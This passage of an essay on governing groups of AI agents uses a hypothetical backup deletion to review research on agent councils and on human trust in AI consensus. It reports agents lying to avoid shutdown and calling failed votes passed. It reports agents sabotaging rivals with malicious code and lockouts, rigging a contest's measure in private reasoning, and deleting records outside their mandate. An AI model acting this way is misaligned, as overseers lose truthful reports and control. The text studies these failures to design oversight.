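Akkil and colleagues counted new constitutional articles but treated compliance as a separate question. The Claude town had the most articles and no crimes, but also the most confirmed deception. In 18 messages, agents begged for credits to avoid shutting down and claimed to have none, though the ledger showed that they had some. One plea sent to five neighbours counts as five messages, so there were far fewer incidents. The town required its researchers to make testable claims, but it was apparently lax about these pleas, which anyone with the ledger could have refuted.

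Agents in the mixed town also presented failed proposals as approved. Flora announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" although the voters had rejected it. Another agent voted on a proposal and, 37 hours after it failed, said it had passed. The town hall marked a proposal for a new resident called Lux as implemented. The surviving agents drew up a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, who never appeared. An investigator who reads "passed" or "implemented" in an agent's message should check the voting record and then whether anything changed.

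The most serious thing a town could do by law was remove a resident. The administrator could already carry out a removal after a vote, so the agents didn't have to invent this power. Emergence AI reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

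Mira could have stopped the removal by voting no, so this is about as close to consent as such a vote can come. But Emergence AI picked the case from a very large set of logs and presents it as a milestone, so it isn't evidence that agents usually vote this way.

### Laws that would remove a member

The fishing agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* seldom passed the removal laws they drafted, and the set-up helps to explain why. Five of them share a lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave behind double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity:

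next stock = the smaller of capacity and 2 × (stock − total catch)

A full lake of 100 therefore recovers if the agents catch 50. The five agents each need 7 fish a round, 35 in total, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. The lake's capacity stays at 100 in the easiest version of the game and falls to 56 in the harshest, where the lake can sustain a catch of only 28, exactly enough for four agents.

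After fishing, the agents can propose laws. Software tests each law's program on a copy of the game, returns faulty programs for repair, and shows voters a preview of the effects. If a majority approves the law, it runs in every later round. Eight models played each version five times. They passed 531 of 2,171 proposals, or 24 per cent, so they did not approve laws automatically.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
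|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare for members | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the member named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents proposed about 367 laws whose previews named a member to be removed, and passed about six. Many of the refusals were sensible, because some of the games had enough fish for everyone. But across three variants of the harshest game, agents passed only 6 per cent of such laws, compared with 34 per cent of removal laws whose previews showed nobody leaving.

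To test whether the form of the law made the difference, a replay had the eight models vote on several versions of one removal law from the logs. The law won approval 8 per cent of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the member, and 55 per cent when the removal would come in a later round. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them described the removal in their own words and so knew that a member might be removed.

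Voting this way has some merit because a general rule can treat members alike. The US Constitution, for example, forbids Congress from passing laws that punish named individuals. But someone can write a rule in general terms that fits only one member.

Agents doing ordinary work might show the same effect. Tully's agents might be reluctant to delete a particular backup, yet willing to agree, months in advance, that "backups over a year old go when the disk passes 95 per cent". They adopt the rule before it affects any files, and the files are later deleted without another vote. An investigator should look for clauses that had not yet taken effect when the agents voted, and check whether anyone tested them on a real file.

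The votes also depended on who would be removed and how the question was worded. Agents running on one Qwen model approved removal laws they had written 85 per cent of the time when the preview named a peer, but 3 per cent when it named the agent itself. In another test, one sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Mira's vote may therefore have depended more on how its situation was described than on any settled wish.

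These communities faced obstacles to survival besides the vote. In the harshest game, 2.5 per cent of communities lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When one agent could pass laws alone, every removal law passed, but the survival rate rose only to 15 per cent, an increase that may be due to chance. A starting fund of 100 units raised the rate to 27.5 per cent (11 of 40 communities), and ten of those 11 kept all five members. The agents could share out the fund, but somebody outside the game had to provide it. Likewise, Tully could have paid for more disk space, but that option never came up in her agents' vote.

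### Three agents told to do incompatible things

The towns and the fishery came with a voting procedure, but in another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to find their own way to settle a conflict. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared server, each in a different language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

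All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled.

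With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, although in some an agent first locked the others out and then let them back in. In many of the successful episodes across the models, agents apologised in notes to one another, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in, leaving the choice of language to people.

But Anthropic counts a truce whenever all three agents accept a settlement, whether they stand down or find another way to decide. So the 98 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the agents left the choice to a person. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents made the choice themselves by holding a contest to see which language performed best.

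In the contest that Anthropic describes, the agent assigned to Rust planned to propose an "objective, verifiable criterion". It expected Rust to win and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and at one point in its reasoning it warned against being seen to shop for a measure. Rust won, and the agents assigned to Go and TypeScript gracefully gave up the program, abandoning their users' instructions.

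### What the contest could not settle

The contest had much of what people look for in a fair procedure. The agents agreed to it in advance, anyone could check the result, and the losers kept their word. Unlike Tully's council, it also gave each side a reason to accept defeat.

However, the choice of measure largely determined the winner. Rust programs tend to run fast, so a speed test favours Rust. A test of how soon a new employee could fix a bug might have favoured one of the other languages. The contest couldn't show which program the users should have. If the user who asked for Go did so because her staff know Go, a faster Rust program that none of them can maintain is no use to her.

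Even with an unbiased measure, the Go agent would have had permission to write a Go version but not to promise that its user would accept Rust if it lost. A lawyer may negotiate a settlement but generally needs the client's agreement before accepting one, however fair the terms. By conceding, the Go agent in effect accepted a settlement that its user had never seen. If the users couldn't agree, the choice belonged to whoever was responsible for the shared server.

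The contest was still much better than the fighting it replaced. The agents could not carry out all three instructions, and agents that keep shutting down one another's work may leave everyone without a working program. A contest ends the fighting and produces some useful figures, and a person can reverse the result as long as the losers keep their code. One might compare the agents to employees whose managers have given them conflicting orders and left for the weekend. Sensible employees would agree on something workable until they can resolve the conflict with their managers on Monday.

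This is a good defence against the charge that the agents should have fought on for their users, but a weaker one against the charge that they should have asked a person, as agents in other episodes did. Waiting would have done little harm if the old Python version still ran. And the employees in the comparison do tell their managers on Monday. The agents could have run the same contest, kept all three versions, left the old program in service and sent the users the results. That would have helped people to decide, but the losers treated the contest's result as the decision.

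Anyone investigating such a contest should find out which agent proposed the measure and what result it expected. The Rust agent wrote about its advantage in its private reasoning, but planned to make its proposal look neutral to the others. An investigator who read only the messages between the agents could easily have thought the proposal was fair.

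## Why people accept the verdict of several agents

Joan Tully reads the entry "Old backup deleted to free space. Approved by the operations council, 3–0." If it had read "storage agent deleted old backup", she might well have asked why. She might accept the council's version without asking, although in both cases the same agent deleted the same file.

People who see three names tend to assume three separate judgements, so they take the agents' agreement as confirmation. A vote count also looks like the result of a procedure, and people associate procedures with fairness. Accepting the verdict takes Tully a second, whereas checking it would mean reading three transcripts and asking the finance team. Researchers have tested these influences one at a time, mostly online and with much less at stake than a company's records.

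### The same arguments from one agent or from five

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) analysed discussions that 93 people had with one, three or five AI agents. The topics were whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. The agents agreed with each person on one topic and disagreed on the other. Everyone got the same arguments, whether from one agent or split among several. People rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after the discussions.

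On average, people who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suspect that some people felt pressured by five agents and resisted. If so, five agents don't always provoke this resistance, since they shifted opinions more than one agent did in *The More, the Stronger?*, where people discussed two paintings.

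One person who faced a single agent reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four who faced three agents and six who faced five. But people found the arguments no more convincing when several agents made them. Song and colleagues conclude that people wanted to fit in with the agents as a social group and didn't treat their agreement as extra evidence. A host agent had also pointed out that the others all agreed, which left some people feeling like outsiders. Tully, reading a log by herself, would feel little of this social pressure.

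### When agreement looks like evidence

On questions with a right answer, people seem to treat agreement as evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had people in Japan predict from short profiles whether someone earned over 50,000 dollars, would reoffend within two years, or would want a second date. They answered, saw the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o put the model's reasons into words. The table shows how people responded to three advisers.

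| Task | Switched to the panel's answer: 3–0 | 2–1 | Kept a right answer when the panel was wrong: 3–0 | 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People had some reason to follow a unanimous panel, because these panels were right more often when they agreed. People accepted more good advice from unanimous panels than from split ones, but also more bad advice. When they initially disagreed with the panel, they ended up right 53 to 57 per cent of the time if it was unanimous and 47 to 51 per cent if it was split. Unanimous cases were probably easier too, since the researchers didn't control which cases split the panel.

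With five advisers, one dissenter cut the rate at which people switched their answers from 67 to 38 per cent on the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 per cent on the dating task. The fall on the income task was smaller and could have been due to chance. Dissent didn't reliably make people more accurate, and on the reoffending task they ended up wrong more often. On two of the tasks, people were three or four points more accurate overall with three advisers than with one, and five advisers did no better than three.

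Tsuchiya and Baba think their result differs from that of Song and colleagues because opinions about policy can't be checked against a correct answer. An experiment with 127 people by Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, fits this explanation. When three agents all disagreed with a person, they changed that person's mind fastest on factual claims and had smaller, less consistent effects on questions of value. If that holds generally, a council's agreement persuades people most on factual claims like "nobody needs this backup". But Song and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of what influenced them, while Tsuchiya and Baba mainly measured what people did, so some of the conflict between their results may come from people not knowing why they changed their minds.

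*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025) reports that showing people several answers from a model did not significantly affect how much they trusted it. They compared the answers for consistency but didn't always see disagreement as a bad sign.

Lee and Lee also tested a gradual change, in which one agent opposed the person from the start and the other two joined it one at a time. By the end, these people were more confident than people who had faced a lone opponent throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even if nothing new has come up. Some people instead became suspicious because the agents switched sides without explanation.

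Seeing another agent stay unconvinced may influence people more than seeing it persuaded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an AI agent urged 480 people to eat better, in most cases while a second agent listened alongside them. When the second agent stayed unconvinced, people's intentions changed by 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than when there was no second agent. When the second agent was persuaded, their intentions changed more than when it stayed unconvinced, but not significantly more than when there was no second agent.

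One agent may be enough if it gives reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas with 165 people. It compared how much people conformed to six actors on a video call and to a robotic voice they took for an AI. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, the actors scored 1.12 and the voice 1.56. When the voice added a sentence or two about an ethical principle, it scored 1.23, which closed three quarters of the gap. So a single agent that gave the reason "unused for eleven months" might have persuaded Tully almost as well as the council did.

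### Having a say

The modern study of why people accept decisions they dislike owes much to the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts, and surveyed about half of them again a year later. Whether people saw the authorities as legitimate depended more on how fairly they felt they had been treated than on whether the outcome favored them. They judged fairness by whether they had a say and whether the official seemed neutral, meant well and treated them with respect. Psychologists call this kind of fairness *procedural justice*.

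Having a say can make a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, set students a work target. Students who could comment beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who could comment only after the target was final still thought it fairer than students who had no say. People evidently value being listened to for its own sake. A company could therefore make a council's decisions more acceptable by inviting comments, even if nobody reads them.

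People subject to an algorithm's decision often trust it less than people who get its advice. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), Newman, Fast and Harmon reported four laboratory experiments and a larger one with 1,654 people in an organisation. People thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them than when a person made the same decisions, because they assumed the algorithm had ignored their circumstances. Tully is in the position of someone taking advice, and the vote saves her trouble. The finance team had no say in losing the file, and may trust the 3–0 vote much less.

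A vote count alone is also a poor explanation for a decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), several participants refused to accept majority support as a justification, and one objected, "That's not a reason". Others wanted to see the tally and the counterarguments, and those who could see how people had voted found that this contributed most to a decision's legitimacy. Some admitted that they questioned the process mainly when they lost.

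Studies disagree about whether human review makes an algorithm's decision seem fairer. Lyons and colleagues found in *What's the Appeal?* (2022) that people preferred a person to review the decision, and thought the review fairest if they could take part in it. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), drawing on earlier research, warns that human oversight alone may not make a decision seem fairer. Perhaps people mainly want a reviewer who will listen to them.

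A human in the loop can also raise acceptance without improving the decision. In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), 292 people chose between an algorithm's predictions and another person's. They chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to correct its worst recommendations, and accuracy fell.

### What makes people check

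*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of checking an AI's answers against a document. People given a few relevant passages were faster than people given the whole document, and about as accurate. People given another AI's explanation were also fast, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes.

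People will look at evidence if it is easy to open. In a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes, 64 per cent of participants opened both passages of evidence for every claim, and only three people opened none. These participants had come to check facts, so a manager with forty log entries to read before a meeting may open less of it. Links alone can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

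### Councils as products

Companies now sell panels of models to the public. Microsoft's research assistant, Researcher, has a Model Council mode that gives the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, the user gets each model's full report and a summary comparing them. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)*, calls the reports "independent" and describes the summary as a cover letter on where the models agree, where they disagree and what each contributed. On its product roadmap, Microsoft (2026) promises that comparing the two will help people "make high-stakes decisions with greater confidence".

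The search company Perplexity also sells a Model Council, which sends a question to three models and has another merge their answers. Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*, a launch listing, advertises "a higher-confidence answer" that highlights consensus and conflicts. *The Star Chamber*, from Mozilla.ai, presents a tool that sends computer code to models from several companies and organises their comments by how far the models agree.

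All three show users where the models disagree, which is much better than reporting "3–0". Their promise of confidence is weaker, because models from different companies share many of their errors. Two models can write their reports independently and still make the same mistake.

Summaries of agents' debates can also be unreliable. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) had agents with conflicting information debate as a crisis committee, then had a model write up their conclusion. On average, the record of the debate supported only 29 per cent of the sentences in the first draft when the conflict was severe, and 18 per cent when it was mild. The test was harsh, because the instructions pushed for consensus and gave the model no way to report that there was none. The percentages also depend on another model's marking.

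Admitting deadlock doesn't have to reduce trust. Masłowski and Chudziak showed 33 people, mostly students and graduates, an invented compromise and a plain report that the agents had failed to agree. On a five-point scale, they rated the compromise 2.45 for trust and the report of failure 3.27. But these readers could also see the debate. Someone who saw only the compromise would have struggled to tell that a model had made it up.

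### Evidence from real workplaces

No experiment described here followed employees who received a council's approval at work and had to answer for acting on it. No one seems to have compared how often managers overturn a council's decisions and a single agent's, either. The organisational experiment by Newman and colleagues concerned algorithms that evaluate staff. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) involved participants from Kiva, a real lending organisation, but they discussed how its website should rank loans. In METR's investigation of the July message board, an AI analyst counted other agents' approval in an agent's favour. That busy managers do the same is a plausible guess from laboratory results.

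### What to ask before accepting a verdict

Tully can ask what each agent answered before it saw the others' answers, but her council has no such first answers to give her. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that when three debating agents started out split 2–1 and ended unanimous, they had usually settled on the majority's first answer, even when it was wrong. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) recommends collecting each model's assessment before showing it the other models' answers or the researcher's own view.

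She should also ask whether any agent saw a reason against the deletion, because asking only who voted no would miss the finance team's note. Then she can ask for the evidence: the access records, the note and her own message from Friday. Lee and Lee propose that software show when agents draw on the same source. Without that feature, she can compare the three stated reasons herself.

The quickest question is who approved the deletion and what that person knew at the time. Here there is no name to give, so she could call the finance team before reading any transcripts.

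## Keeping a group's decisions within a human mandate

Joan Tully could call the finance team on Monday to find out how much damage the deletion had done, but that wouldn't bring the backup back. Her best chance to prevent the loss was on Friday evening, when she could still choose which decisions the agents could make among themselves and which had to come to her. Anyone who sets up a group of agents faces the same choices in roughly the same order, and each has drawbacks.

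### What the group may settle by itself

The simplest protection is a list of actions the agents may take without asking, plus a rule for everything else. Tully wrote the list but gave no rule for actions that were neither on it nor plainly forbidden. A rule such as "Ask me before you delete anything else" would have covered the backup.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped to write, recommends explicit rules about what agents must not do. It also advises that designers or operators, never the agents, decide when an action needs human approval. In one of its examples, someone outside the IT team asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account permits it. The list of forbidden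 actions should therefore also determine what each account can do. Tully's list didn't, and the storage agent could delete anything on the disk.

Agents can get around a limit on the size of each action by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If Tully had let the agents delete up to 50 gigabytes at a time, they could have removed a 400-gigabyte backup in eight pieces without breaking the rule. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an approval system that prevents this by also limiting the total over a period.

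The main objection to lists is that nobody can write down everything a general-purpose agent might do. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that many agent projects never get past the trial stage because risk assessors won't sign off on behaviour they can't describe in advance. Other projects get past it only by reducing the job to routine steps. Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, wrote the report for Australia's industry department, which published it in August. It isn't government policy, and it offers organisations a range of controls without prescribing any. For example, people could approve each of an agent's plans separately instead of approving the agent once. For a weekend's work on one server, a short list and a rule to ask about anything irreversible would probably be enough.

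### Stopping and approving

Any agent should be able to stop an action, but no agent or group of agents should be able to authorise one that isn't on the list. This is because a mistaken stop usually delays the work, while a mistaken approval can lead to the loss of the records. If Tully had told the database agent that it could block any deletion, the agent could clearly have used the finance team's note as grounds for blocking this one.

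The more agents can object, the more good work they will block. Suppose each agent wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound proposals, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* agents blocks a sound proposal is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

or 14 per cent for three agents and 64 per cent for twenty. Copies of one model would tend to object to the same proposals, so the real figure would be lower, but a large group still needs some limit. One option is to let a stop on a reversible action lapse after a while unless the objector gives a reason. A stop on an irreversible action should last until a person lifts it.

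Stopping can also do harm, as when an agent shuts down a payment service to protect a log file. An agent's right to stop should therefore cover new actions but not running services, unless the owner has said otherwise. When a person shuts down a coordinator, the order should also apply to the agents that the coordinator created because, as Reid and colleagues point out, these can otherwise keep running with nobody watching them.

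The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would let agents approve more. They suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well for actions with high stakes. An owner who adopts this rule gives the agents' vote a mandate, which seems reasonable for something like moving logs between disks. But the vote is a weaker safety check than it looks, because copies of one model share many of their mistakes. The same guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably have kept Tully's agents away from the payment service.

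### When nobody answers

Approval by silence suits actions that the agents can undo. If the storage agent announces that it will move the old logs in ten minutes and nobody objects, it can still move them back later. For an irreversible action, silence should count as a no. The agent on the July message board that gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a proposal learned very little from their silence, and a person asleep at two in the morning would need much longer to respond.

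The decision is harder when waiting also does damage. Suppose Tully's phone had been off, and the service was going to stop taking payments at five. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that agents should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but somebody has to decide what happens if that person doesn't answer. Tully could have settled this on Friday by writing "if you can't reach me, let the service stop". If the backup had been hers to delete, she could instead have written "delete it rather than lose a morning's sales". Either instruction would have been a human decision about which loss to accept. Without one, the agents should have left the backup alone, because sales could resume later but a deleted backup couldn't be recovered.

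### An approval for one action

When an action needs a person's approval, the approval should come from a named individual with the power to give it, cover one exact action, and expire. Online payments in Europe already work roughly this way, under rules that tie the payer's code to the amount and the payee, so that changing either cancels the code. Kodathala and colleagues turn the idea into a test for agents, in which an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent couldn't have produced the approval and it covers exactly the action that then runs.

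In this design, the agent sends its proposed action to a separate program that it cannot alter. The program stores the action and uses it to write the description that appears on the person's phone. The person's approval applies only to that stored action, can be used once, and expires after a set time. If the agent later submits different details, the program rejects them. The check is outside the model so that it doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on how well the model understood its instructions.

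An approver's decision depends heavily on who writes the description of the proposed action. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent's proposed email also copied in a stranger. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they read the agent's own description, which omitted the stranger, and refused it when the description came from the email itself. Over a wider set of attacks, using descriptions drawn from the action itself raised the share that the models caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The study tested no people, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a tired manager would notice.

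Common software for building agents often fails their test. They examined ten such frameworks and were able to test whether eight approval mechanisms ran the action that was approved. Three passed, one passed in part, and in the other four the action could change after approval. Several frameworks would also run an action twice on one approval if someone restored an earlier saved state.

A small shop doesn't need to build the whole system. In these experiments, confirming on a separate phone was not measurably better than a trustworthy confirmation on the same machine. Tully could get much of the benefit from a short program that checks the storage agent's delete commands and blocks the deletion of any file outside her list until the right person has approved it. For this backup, that person was someone in finance. People also have to write the rule about whose approval is enough, which sets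 the authority cut.

Permission can change while agents are working. Reid and colleagues recommend checking it again at every sensitive step, since a request from another agent doesn't prove that the requested action is permitted. Checking only at the start would miss a withdrawal of permission halfway through a long task, which should interrupt the work.

### A working route to a person

A rule that agents must ask a person is of little use if they can't reach one. Tully could have named a substitute and had the agents send a test page on Friday while she was still at her desk. The person they reach should also be able to answer the question. Tully could say how much a few hours without payments would hurt, but only finance could say whether the audit was over.

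Forms can prompt agents to ask for missing information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent as ordinary text. The text doesn't mention a departure city or a class of ticket, so the booking agent guesses and buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, a blank "departure airport" field would make the booking agent stop and ask. A deletion form with a field for the person who approved it could work the same way. Tully's coordinator would have had to leave that field blank or make up an approver.

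Giving agents a good way to reach a person helps less when they are already doing something they shouldn't. Anderson suggests that the agents on the July board probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. That may be why none of them is known to have reported it. Owners therefore also need alarms that don't rely on the agents to raise them. Anderson recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

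### Objections and sources in the record

Agents can mistake their own records for evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one agent, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people while organising an event. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people kept telling them it wasn't real.

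The heading "operations council" could gain authority in much the same way if next month's agents found it in the shared folder. To prevent this, the record should show who created each entry and on what evidence. For each approval, it should state who gave it, the exact action they approved, and what they saw before agreeing. It should also keep any objection or contrary fact, including one that didn't change the result, because a tally of 3–0 would leave out information such as the finance team's note.

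Agents shouldn't be able to rewrite the record. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping logs where agents have no write access, and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. They also warn that complete logs are often so long and repetitive that people struggle to find anything useful. A page at the front listing the decisions may therefore help readers more than additional detail in the log.

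### What these rules cost

The most obvious problem with requiring human approval is delay, though the delay is often small. Approval fatigue is worse. If agents send forty requests a night and each takes three minutes to judge properly, that is two hours of work, and by the thirtieth request most people will be approving without judging properly. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on repeated requests within a run in any of the seven frameworks where they could measure it. Their own design limits repeated requests, but floods of requests still got past a simulated human approver 45 to 60 per cent of the time.

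Reid and colleagues propose treating a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. The organisation sets a maximum number of reviews per person, tracks how fast people decide and how often they refuse, and slows the agents down or adds reviewers when the load is too high. It can also put requests it knows are bad in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. A shop where Joan Tully is the only reviewer can't add others, so it has to send her fewer requests by putting more harmless actions on the list of those that don't need her approval.

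Strict rules also block legitimate work, and a system that refuses everything will look perfectly safe if one counts only its disasters. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, therefore score a control on pairs of cases, one in which the action is forbidden and one in which it is authorised and the task needs it:

*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*

Here *D* is 1 if the forbidden action goes through and 0 if it doesn't, and *A* is 1 if the authorised action succeeds and 0 if it fails. The control scores 1 only if it blocks the forbidden action and lets the authorised one succeed, so banning every deletion or permitting every deletion would score 0.

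Controls based only on the type of information, such as "confidential", blocked most forbidden uses but never got both halves of a pair right. When the control identified the particular item and software enforced the decision, the score rose to about 99 per cent. For Tully, the equivalent is a rule about this backup and its owner rather than backups in general.

The same experiments show why it isn't enough to check agents one at a time. Several agents may each pass a harmless-looking piece of a confidential record to another agent, which combines the pieces and sends the record to the wrong person. In 480 constructed cases, checks on the separate pieces let through 413 forbidden actions, while a check on the combined material let through none. Both methods allowed 459 of 480 authorised actions. In a smaller test where models wrote the messages themselves, however, authorised actions succeeded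 in only 15 of 60 pairs, because agents often failed to reassemble the record or finish the task.

Finally, people may approve what they don't understand. Tully might have agreed to "Permanently delete this 400-gigabyte backup", an accurate description, without knowing about the audit. A request should include the best reason against the action or, if the agents found none, a list of where they looked. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers some finished work and asking them to reconstruct what happened and where they could have stepped in. If reviewers can't do this, their approval isn't a real check on the agents' decisions.

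### Institutions run by agents

All these rules assume an owner who can impose them on every agent in the group. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, and contrast it with two harder situations. In federated governance, several organisations run agents under a shared agreement. In open environments, nobody is in charge, and each organisation can only restrict its own agents and distrust the rest. In both situations, no single person can write the list, because the agents belong to many owners.

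AgentCity, the agent economy designed by Ruan and Zhang, tries to keep agents' decisions within a human mandate by building institutions with separate powers. Agents make laws, software carries them out, and people judge the results. Humans write the founding rules and the voting procedure, so the agents' laws cover only the work itself.

At least five agents must sponsor a proposal. An official agent publishes performance data, the voters record their preferences in a straw poll, and then they debate for up to three rounds in random order. Each agent ranks all the options, and at least 60 per cent of agents must take part. The winner is the option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. The straw poll is a good idea because debate can easily produce agreement without evidence, and the poll preserves what each agent thought beforehand.

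Software then checks the winning proposal against the founding rules. It tests whether the budget is within bounds, whether there are agents with the skills to do the work, whether the three powers remain separate, and whether the tasks fit together. An official agent copies the approved terms into a standard contract, and software compares the two value by value. Agents bid for the work. They must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of their records before anyone evaluates the work, so that they can't rewrite the records later. Software can freeze an agent that behaves unusually and reject output that breaks the rules.

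Apart from writing the founding rules, people intervene mainly after something has gone wrong. A panel of at least five people can freeze or release operations, change the founding rules and order penalties, which come out of the deposit of the agent's human owner. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which sets out the same separation of powers, calls this human role "reactive". That works for a missed deadline but much less well for a deleted backup, because a penalty can't restore the file. None of the four checks tests whether the people affected have agreed, so the founding rules would have to protect the finance team's records explicitly.

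Votes are also hard to count fairly when anyone can register many agents. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. AgentCity gives every agent one vote and requires a deposit to register, so an owner who pays 88 deposits gets 88 votes. The design flags agents that rank options in suspiciously similar ways, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that it may miss small or occasional alliances.

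When the design was published, the only completed test was a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. The main trial, forty runs with 200 agents each, was still under way. It used fixed rules in place of human judges, so it can't show whether real judges would keep up, or whether owners who lose money would make their agents behave better. The design also assumes that the official agents are honest. On its default settings, it would pay out 98,700 dollars a month and take in 51,000 until people adjusted the fees and rewards.

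The planned "endogenous compliance premium" measure compares agents whose rules are enforced by software with agents whose rules exist only in their prompts. A positive result would usefully show that enforcement works, but it would not show that agents obey a rule more readily because they wrote it. The name is misleading because it suggests the effect that Dal Bó and colleagues found, in which people cooperated more under a rule they had voted for.

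AgentCity has a human mandate, since people adopt its founding rules before the agents vote on anything. It may be useful where many owners' agents have to work together, but a shop with only Joan Tully and three agents doesn't need such a system. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose.

### Judging the deleted backup

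Tully's agents decided to delete one particular file permanently, although the log entry makes this sound like routine work to free space.

Her message told the agents to page her once they had used up the ways of making room that she had allowed. They held a vote instead, which makes the vote an overriding procedure. Their best defence, that "keep the payment service running" covered emergencies, fails because they had almost three hours left and her phone was on. It might have been persuasive at 4:55 with her phone off. Even if Tully had said yes, they would still have needed the finance team's permission.

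Only the storage agent's vote added any evidence, so the three votes did not amount to three separate judgements. The database agent also withheld the one known reason to wait. Even if the council had been entitled to decide, this would have been a poor way to do it.

Its name added nothing to its authority, because the coordinator had made it up. It only made the entry look more official on Monday.

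All three agents helped cause the loss, but the shop has to answer to whoever needed the records. Within the shop, whoever gave the storage agent an account that could delete anything has the most to explain. Tully is less to blame because her instructions were reasonable, if incomplete. If she now learns about the note and doesn't tell finance, she will be at fault for that.

Suppose the shop's owner, who had the right to dispose of any of its records, had also told the agents on Friday, "You decide what stays on the disk, old backups included." The deletion would then have fallen within a mandate. The agents wouldn't have needed to page anyone, and the vote would have been just an improvised way to make a choice that one agent could have made alone. The deletion would have been careless but authorised.

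Since the owner was entitled to decide and had let the agents choose, the finance team could complain only that the permission was too broad and that the agents had done poor work. The database agent should still have passed on the note, because an owner who delegates storage decisions presumably wants the agents to consider the staff's requests. If the law required the shop to keep those records until the audit ended, even the owner couldn't have given permission to delete them.

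The table shows what the log should have contained in each case. Only the lines on permission and human approval differ. If software had required this entry before the deletion, the missing permission alone would have stopped it.

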